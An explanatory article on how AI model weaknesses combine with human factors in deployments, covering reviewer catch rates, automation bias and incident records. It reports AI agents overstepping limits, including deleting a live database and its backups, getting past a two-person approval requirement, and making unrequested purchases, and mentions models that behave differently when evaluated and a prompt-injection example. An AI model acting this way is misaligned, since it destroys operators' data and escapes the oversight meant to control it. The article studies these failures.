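# Human factors that combine with technical AI vulnerabilities in production deployments

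## Model weaknesses, human factors and the people involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in everyday use can fail for technical reasons, human reasons or both. A *model weakness* is a technical property of an AI model that makes it produce wrong, excessive or manipulable behaviour. A *human factor* is a feature of how people perceive, decide or organise their work that affects whether a system fails. Many failures require both a model that errs and people who trusted it, gave it too much access or were not paying attention.

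A database deletion by an AI agent in 2026 involved both a technical vulnerability and human factors. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, towards a goal a user has set. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case among 695 documented incidents with deployed AI systems. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing routine work for a company called PocketOS on a staging system, the copy that developers use for trials. It used an access token, a kind of digital key, whose stated purpose was managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to destroy the company's live data, though nothing about the token made that clear. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

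The human factors in such a failure are often organisational. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation paths and weak control over changes among the conditions that influence whether anyone detects and contains a technical fault. It also lists automation bias, the habit of favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace that bias to the individual's knowledge and beliefs, the design of the interface, and the organisation's rules and training.

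### Production and testing

A production deployment is a system that its intended users rely on for actual work. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how engineers turn prototypes into products, defines a production system as a software product with one or more machine-learning components that serve end users. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave agent builders finer categories. A system is in active production when its target users use it in a live operational environment. A pilot reaches only a controlled group, and a research artifact never goes into production. Pan and colleagues count pilots as deployed, which is sensible because a pilot connected to real accounts can lose real data.

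An error in production affects someone's files, bank account or medical treatment instead of a test score, and nobody there has the right answer in advance, as engineers usually do in a test. Test results are also a poor guide to behaviour in production, for reasons mostly unrelated to how hard the tasks are. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of tasks that were identical except for one block of text stating what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% of runs without it. Users seldom write such a block, so a test that includes one puts the agent in an easier situation than it will usually meet in production. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use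 and change their behaviour in response.

Most tests leave out the people as well. *READY or Not* (2026), on agents in companies, argues that what matters is the combined reliability of the agent and the humans who oversee it, and that agents with similar scores when tested alone can need very different amounts of oversight to reach the same target. Human involvement is common in practice. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The answers date from 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading them as fixed estimates.

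### Six model weaknesses

The examples in this table are invented.

| Weakness | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (often called hallucination) | Presents false content as fact | A chatbot supports a drug dose with a guideline that no medical body ever issued |
| Unrequested action | Does more than the user asked | An agent sent to fix a typo on a web page also upgrades the shop's payment software |
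| Sycophancy | Agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy | A founder calls her sales forecast cautious, and the assistant agrees, though it assumes that revenue will triple in a year |
| Misperception | Misreads an image, a sound or sensor data | A delivery robot's camera takes a glass door for an open doorway |
| Omission | Leaves out something important | A summary of a lease covers the rent and skips the clause that lets the landlord end it at 30 days' notice |
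| Openness to prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them | A recruiting assistant ranks a candidate first because invisible text in the CV instructs it to |

How often a model fabricates depends heavily on the task. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented names of software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download by name. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and the lowest rate was about the same as that of the best model in 2024. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked academic references from ten models and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the lowest rate in the package study and the highest in the reference study. A user's good experience with a model on one kind of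 task is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable on another.

Qu and colleagues call an agent's action "overeager" if the user's request doesn't authorise it, openly or by implication, and it either changes something, such as a file or a running process, or reads a place marked as sensitive, such as the folder that holds login keys. In one of their scenarios, the user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, and another looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted that file. They still completed the tidy-up, so they would have received full marks on an ordinary test of ability.

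It is less clear whether this weakness lies in the model or in the product built around it. Qu and colleagues found overstepping rates of 5.4% to 27.7% in three products with permissive default settings, and 0.2% to 4.5% in a fourth that asks before it continues. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so whoever chooses the product and its settings partly determines how often the agent oversteps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind of overstepping, also attributes the differing patterns of failure to the agents' tools more than to the underlying model, and calls the behaviour "pervasive yet silent". But the model also matters, since changing it within one product changed the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

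Omissions by AI systems get less attention than fabrications but may do more damage, at least in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems questions that general physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate the possible courses of action. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are also hard to catch, because when an urgent test is missing from the list, the doctor has no doubtful recommendation to look up.

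Real cases of the other weaknesses are easy to find, though some fit more than one label. Kahn and colleagues describe a misperception behind the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the driver-assistance system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into cutting prices, giving away goods and buying a live fish, until the business went broke. Wang and colleagues classify this as gradual drift from a goal, but sycophancy seems to describe it at least as well. Prompt injection is the only one of these weaknesses that requires an attacker; a loosely worded request, for example, is enough for an overeager agent to go too far.

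### Developers, operators, users, reviewers and outsiders

The *developer* trains the model or builds the product around it. The *operator*, a person or organisation, configures and runs the system and decides what it may access. The *user* gives it tasks or acts on its output. A *reviewer* must approve or check an output or action before it takes effect. An *affected outsider* has none of these roles but bears the consequences of the system's use.

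These are roles, and one person can hold several. Take a freelance programmer who installs a coding agent on her laptop and saves her client's passwords where it can read them. She is the operator. When she types a task she is the user, and when a box pops up asking whether the agent may run a command she is the reviewer, probably while thinking about the task. The client's customers are outsiders. Pan and colleagues allowed for such overlap in their survey, where respondents could mark the same user as someone who starts tasks, approves results, passively observes and steps in to correct. (Their label for a person who starts and guides tasks is "operator", a different sense from the one above.)

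Overlap matters because some safeguards work only if two roles belong to two people. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division had the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally required sign-off from two people, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and got past that requirement. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In Wang and colleagues' interpretation, the agent took the engineer's place in the approval process along with the engineer's permissions, and the engineer no longer made the decisions.

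Outsiders are in the worst position to protect themselves. Another agent in Wang and colleagues' collection removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking service to find out what it could do, and could not put the stranger back. The stranger had no relationship with the agent or its user and no way to intervene.

### Active errors and latent conditions

Accident researchers had terms for such combinations long before AI agents existed. *Human error* (2000), by the psychologist James Reason, addresses doctors but takes its examples from hazardous industries generally. It divides the causes of accidents into two kinds. Active errors, which Reason calls "active failures", are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and procedural violations) by people in direct contact with the system. Their effect is immediate and usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators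 switched off one safety system after another, and the explosion followed.

Latent conditions arise from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. A latent condition is a flaw in design, access or procedure that goes unnoticed, sometimes for years, until another error exposes it. The decision that created it was not necessarily a bad one. According to Reason, latent conditions make errors more likely in the workplace, through time pressure, understaffing or fatigue, and create lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody can trust or procedures that nobody can follow. In his account, nearly all accidents combine active errors with latent conditions. The exact form of the next slip is hard to predict, but a latent condition can be found beforehand. On any day before the deletion, someone at PocketOS could have listed what the token could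 do.

This case also doesn't quite fit Reason's scheme, because his active errors are all human acts and here a program performed the deletion. An agent operates the equipment directly, as the nurse or control-room operator does in his examples, while people are left to set permissions and glance at approvals, so more of the human contribution is latent.

In his best-known image, Reason compares a hazardous system's layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes continually open, shut and move. Some layers are engineered, some rely on people, and some consist of procedures. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all. For a coding agent, the slices might be the model's training, the limits on its permissions, a reviewer and a backup stored somewhere the agent cannot reach. The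 protection that imperfect layers give together can be calculated, and it depends on whether they fail independently.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that the image draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. This is a limitation for AI systems, because someone who plants a prompt injection is looking for holes in the defenses. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the model as a chain-of-events account and warns that the assumptions in any accident model shape what investigators find. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model will look for the barrier that failed, but may not ask how a good record in one layer made the people in the next one careless.

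### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Reason's scheme covers accidents of every kind. The standard terms for how people deal with automation specifically come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. *Use* is voluntarily switching an automated aid on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting an aid that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the person's job consists of whatever tasks were not automated.

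*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) notes that both errors are common, so general advice to trust machines less would reduce misuse but increase disuse.

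False alarms are a frequent cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute them to neglect of the base rate, which is how common the thing to be detected is. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector flags 99% of fraudulent payments and 5% of honest ones. Among 100,000 payments, it raises 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A clerk who stops reading the alarms is right that most are false, but will miss the real frauds among them.

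Abuse occurs when a deployment is planned, before anyone uses the system. Parasuraman and Riley say that it promotes both misuse and disuse, and in Reason's terms it is a latent condition. A company that hands its refunds to an agent and leaves one employee to approve 400 of them a day has created the conditions for overreliance, whatever that employee's character.

Two of these words now cause confusion. In AI policy, "misuse" usually means deliberate harm, such as using a model to write malicious software, so *overreliance* is a clearer term for acting on an AI system's output more than its accuracy justifies. The "human operators" in the 1997 article are the people who work directly with the automation, who would be called users if it were an AI system.

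### Belief, observation and decision

"They trusted it too much" can describe at least three different failings. Overconfidence is a false belief that the system, or one's own control over it, is more reliable than it is. Weak monitoring is a failure to observe what the system is doing. Misplaced trust, in the sense of overreliance, is a decision to act on the output. The 2002 book chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* makes part of this distinction by separating appraisal errors, which are wrong estimates of the value of the automated or manual option, from errors in the choice itself.

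Overconfidence, bad decisions and weak monitoring can each occur without the others. An overconfident manager may believe that an agent has no route to the live database and still read its log every evening. An analyst who knows that a model gets one figure in twenty wrong may make the bad decision to paste its table into a report anyway, because the report is due at five. Kahn and colleagues illustrate weak monitoring with an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before the 2016 crash. He wrote that he had grown so comfortable that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". McNeill knew the rule but had stopped watching because the system had worked well so far, which is automation complacency.

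The three also reinforce one another. A person who believes a system is safe watches it less, and so sees fewer of the errors that would correct the belief. But a remedy for one may not affect the others. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, its software update addressed observation: it made the warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update addressed drivers' beliefs about the car only through a text summary, which they could skip.

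## How human and model errors combine

In a *combined failure*, a model makes an error and a person fails to stop it in time, and the harm would not have happened if either had performed adequately. Wang and colleagues record a clear case, in which Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with academic references and a court quotation that a model had fabricated. An academic outside the firm noticed after publication. Accurate output would have prevented the failure, and so would a Deloitte employee who looked up the references.

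In a pure model failure, the harm would have happened no matter how well people did their part. In a pure human failure, the model performed adequately and a person caused the harm, as when a pharmacist overrides a correct warning that two drugs interact. Sometimes either error alone would have caused the harm. Suppose a model recommends an overdose to a nurse who has misread the patient's weight and would have given an overdose regardless. Correcting only one error would not have protected the patient, so this is not a combined failure under the test.

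The test's result also depends on whose conduct the investigator examines. Apple's AI sent users a summary of BBC alerts that named a darts player as champion before the final had taken place. For users, this was a pure model failure, because the notification went out as soon as the model produced it and they could not have stopped it. But someone at Apple had decided to send summaries without review. To apply the test, which identifies causes but does not assign blame, an investigator has to name a person and a standard of adequate conduct for that role. Otherwise almost every model failure would count as a combined one, because someone could always have left the system off.

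### The rate of uncaught errors

Let *p* be the model's error rate, the share of its outputs that contain an error. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer stops before they do harm. The reviewer misses the remaining share, 1 − *c*, so the rate of uncaught errors is

*p* × (1 − *c*).

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs, with invented figures.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors uncaught |
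|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 200 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 35 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 50 | 45 |

If a reviewer catches 80% of a model's errors, switching to a model that errs a quarter as often leaves a quarter as many uncaught errors, provided the reviewer stays as careful. If the catch rate falls to 30%, most of the improvement disappears, and below 20% the new model leaves more uncaught errors than the old one. In general, the improvement is lost once the share of errors the reviewer misses rises by the same factor as the model's error rate fell, which here means a fourfold rise from 20% to 80%.

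Higher volume can also cancel out a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

An 80% catch rate is too high to assume for some kinds of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, so a catch rate measured for one kind of reviewer and error may not apply to others.

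Reviewers also misjudge how well they catch errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

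According to *READY or Not*, similar agents can need very different amounts of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the supporting figures. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but one needed 39.2% human review to reach 76% reliability and the other needed 29.6%.

### Why the catch rate depends on the error rate

The table changes *p* and *c* separately, but in practice *c* tends to fall when *p* does. One reason is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% of targets when only 1% did.

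People could miss more targets when targets are rare for two reasons. They might become less able to tell a target from its surroundings, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one, which is a shift in criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations but no reliable change in sensitivity. If the same holds for AI output, a reviewer who rarely meets errors can still recognise them but is more likely to let a doubtful line pass.

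The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, and the analysis left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because of incomplete reporting. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. People who review AI output rarely get this feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the effect for them.

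Expertise does not seem to protect against this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in ordinary work, where cancer is rare, than in that session.

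Boredom may explain much of the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This result is correlational, because the experiment relied on self-reports of mind wandering and did not manipulate it.

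How far these findings apply to AI output is uncertain. Finding a letter or a tumour in an image is a different task from working out whether a contract clause is wrong. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Few studies went below 1%, where the error rate of the better model in the table would fall.

The low-prevalence effect probably offsets only part of the gain from a better model. At the miss rates in the original figures, a reviewer of 10,000 images would miss 350 targets if 5,000 were present (7%) and 30 if 100 were present (30%). The miss rate roughly quadruples, but there are one-fiftieth as many targets. The catch rate would fall below 20%, as in the last row of the table, only if the reviewer stopped checking most of the time.

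That can be a sensible decision. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft. Let *t* be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance of still having missed it is e^(−*V*/*t*). An error that the worker finds costs *R* minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs a larger number, *D*, later on. One more minute of checking then saves, on average,

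*p* × e^(−*V*/*t*) × (*D* − *R*) / *t* minutes.

The worker should continue until that saving falls to one minute, which happens when

*p* × e^(−*V*/*t*) = *t* / (*D* − *R*).

The left side is the rate of uncaught errors. The right side doesn't contain *p*, so a worker who checks for the optimal time lets through errors at the same rate whether the model is good or poor. With Lijo's figures of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it gets through, that rate is 0.85%. The worker then catches 83% of errors when the model errs in 5% of drafts, 58% at 2% and 15% at 1%. If the model's error rate is below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves, and the worker should stop. Until the model reaches that point, improving it makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the rate of uncaught errors.

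This worker knows the true error rate and considers all the harm an uncaught error would cause. Real reviewers often do neither. A reviewer has reason to stop sooner if somebody else will bear the consequences, and one who underestimates the error rate checks too little. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are lets through ten times as many as one who knows the true rate, as long as the reviewer still checks at all.

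Lijo tested the effect of such a belief on an AI reviewer, which checked financial figures in drafts by another model. The true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave that rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The test used one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but provides little evidence about people.

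Dissanayake and colleagues found hints of a similar effect in people. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the preceding task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness after a visible error may not last long.

### Two reviewers are rarely two independent checks

Adding a second reviewer may not raise a low catch rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies for missed rare targets. Having two people search together did not improve detection. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and this also increased false alarms.

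Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of errors get past both. But the second reviewer may find the same errors difficult. If that reviewer misses 80% of what the first one missed, 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% get past both. Of the 200 errors in the worked example, one reviewer would miss 40. Adding an independent second reviewer would reduce that to 8, but adding one who misses 80% of those 40 would reduce it only to 32.

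Nuclear safety engineers have a standard formula for such dependence, from the 1983 THERP handbook on human error. If a person would normally fail at a task with probability *k*, the probability after a previous failure is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*, where *d* is the degree of dependence. The next table applies the formula to reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, using the handbook's five levels of dependence and the 80% example.

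| Dependence | *d* | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| The 80% example | 75% | 80% | 16% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The handbook documented no basis for its values of *d*, and engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, made preliminary estimates from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, *d* ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the "moderate" level. This evidence is thin because each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, every listed pair had failed together at least once, and the same student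 performed both actions. Still, the results suggest that assuming independence is risky.

The most likely source of dependence is a shared misunderstanding. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a paper about another method for estimating human error, distinguishes slips, such as pressing the wrong button, from mistakes, which come from misunderstanding the situation. A slip doesn't make an operator more likely to err at the next step, but a mistake does until new information corrects the misunderstanding. Using a different crew doesn't guarantee independence, because both crews can absorb the same assumption from the organisation's culture. By the same reasoning, having two managers read an agent's summary of its own work is little better than having one read it. A manager who checks the database to see what changed is more likely to notice an error in the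 summary.

AI reviewers also tend to make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap in nine models. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

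Choosing models from different developers probably makes their errors less correlated, though perhaps less so as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested whether probes, which read a model's internal activity, give more independent judgements than the model's answers do. Probes made fewer shared errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25).

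### Severity and reversibility

So far this section has counted every error the same, but a reviewer can catch most errors and still miss the ones that do the most damage. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a month, of which 95 are formatting slips that cost €1 each to fix and five are payments of €10,000 to the wrong account. A reviewer who catches only the slips has a 95% catch rate and lets through €50,000 of damage, while one who catches only the payments has a 5% catch rate and lets through €95. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying each kind of error's rate by the share that goes uncaught and the damage each one does, then adding up the results.

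Lijo uses the severity of errors to decide whether an AI tool is worth having. He divides the time the tool saves by the extra errors it lets through to get a break-even time per error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three uncaught errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were correct. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were correct. The tool was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo.

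That calculation assumes that somebody can undo the error. Reversibility affects the catch rate because it determines how long a reviewer has to catch the error. A lawyer can correct a wrong clause in a draft contract until the client signs. Once an agent has deleted a database and its backups, noticing the error a minute later doesn't help. Wang and colleagues count 42 incidents in which the people affected could not undo the action or obtain a lasting correction. They point out that nobody can add an undo function afterwards if the action has destroyed what a reversal would need, so reversibility depends on what the operator lets the agent do.

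### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Reviewers also introduce errors, by changing outputs that were right. If a reviewer spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, the final error rate is

*p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

In the first row of the worked example, the model errs in 2% of outputs and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of correct outputs, the final error rate is 0.4% + 1.96% = 2.36%, which is worse than no review. Review reduces errors only if *f*, the share of correct outputs spoiled, is below *pc* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's error rate and *c* is the catch rate. This limit falls as the model improves, from about 1.6% here to about 0.4% for the model that errs in 0.5% of outputs.

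A person and an AI system can therefore do worse together than the better of them does alone, and on average in experiments they do. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. The combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above humans alone but 0.23 below the better of the two alone. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when that was the human and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

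The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using almost entirely different studies. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found that humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, or 0.20 below once the researchers excluded outlying experiments. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one, which was compiled by hand.

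Results varied widely between experiments. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may differ in other ways. The averages mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. They cast doubt on the assumption that adding a reviewer always improves a decision. But they provide little information about rare, severe errors, so they are a poor reason to remove a person who can stop an agent from deleting a database.

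### What 695 incidents can and cannot show

Public records of real incidents show what errors look like outside the laboratory, but they contain mainly errors that got through, whereas experiments can count every error, including those that reviewers catch. Wang and colleagues started from 3,754 records in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database as of June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the source reports and excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no breakdown between the agent and people. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants.

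Two of the researchers built the categories by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping the descriptions and revising the groups over more than 16 rounds. They ended with 12 failure modes, and one incident can belong to several. They also coded the agent's autonomy in each incident. It was low in 453 incidents, meaning the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high in the other 242, meaning the agent took the lead and the user delegated, approved or observed. The table gives the five most common modes and one less common mode that occurred almost entirely at high autonomy.

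| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
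| Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends less on the model's competence than on the *deployment configuration*. By this they mean how much the agent does before a person is next involved, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the result. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent that could only report back would have returned a list.

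The claim is plausible, but incident records cannot establish it because no two incidents involve the same model and task in different configurations. Qu and colleagues' experiment with coding agents is better evidence. It supports a weaker version of the claim, since both the product and the model affected how often an agent overstepped.

The counts do not show how common any failure is, because nobody knows how many times people used these agents without incident. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the counts' relative sizes. Journalists and volunteers supply the records, so the records probably overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. Errors that reviewers catch inside a company rarely become public, so the records cannot show how often reviewers catch errors. The 453 incidents at low autonomy may simply reflect how many people used chatbots during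 the decade the records cover, since most high-autonomy cases are recent.

The collection is also incomplete. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents. The researchers also did not apply a counterfactual test. The 695 incidents include cases such as Apple's darts notification, where no user could have prevented the harm, so the share of combined failures is unknown.

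## Operator overconfidence

Operator overconfidence is the gap between how reliable an operator believes an AI system is and how reliable it actually is. Suppose an operator gives an agent 20 tasks every working day and believes that it will destroy something important once in 10,000 tasks. The operator would expect the first accident to take about two years on average. If the true rate is one in 500, it should take about five weeks.

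Experience corrects such a belief slowly, because a dangerous agent and a safe one look alike at first. If an agent causes an accident in one of every 500 tasks, the chance of completing 200 tasks without an accident is 0.998^200, or about 67%. After two weeks and 200 tasks, about two out of three operators would have seen no accidents, which would seem to confirm their belief.

Operators can be overconfident about the model's competence, for instance by assuming that an agent will understand a task and choose a sensible way to do it. They can also be overconfident about written instructions, by assuming that an agent will not do what its prompt forbids, or about the safeguards around the model, which include access limits, approval steps and backups. An operator can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, someone who expects an agent to make mistakes may leave it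 unrestricted because there is a backup, but the backup is not a reliable safeguard if the agent can delete it.

Overconfidence is different from ignorance and from knowingly taking a risk. A manager who doesn't know that a colleague has connected an agent to the payroll system has no belief about its reliability. A programmer who runs an agent on a test database, aware that it may wipe the data and that rebuilding takes ten minutes, has probably made a sensible choice. One way to distinguish overconfidence from deliberate risk-taking is to ask whether the person would change the setup on learning the facts. An overconfident operator would, while the programmer would carry on. This test also covers unstated assumptions. Few people consciously think that a digital key cannot delete their database, but many store the key as if they did.

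### How far beliefs about AI assistance differ from results

The clearest measurement of such a gap comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced programmers faster at their normal work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial. Each programmer listed real tasks from a software project they regularly contributed to, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. When programmers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

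| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken about 80. This contradicted the working times they had logged themselves. The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is not close to a 20% saving.

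The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects, so inexperience with the work does not explain the error. Fewer than half of them had used Cursor before, which may help explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not occur in other settings or with later models.

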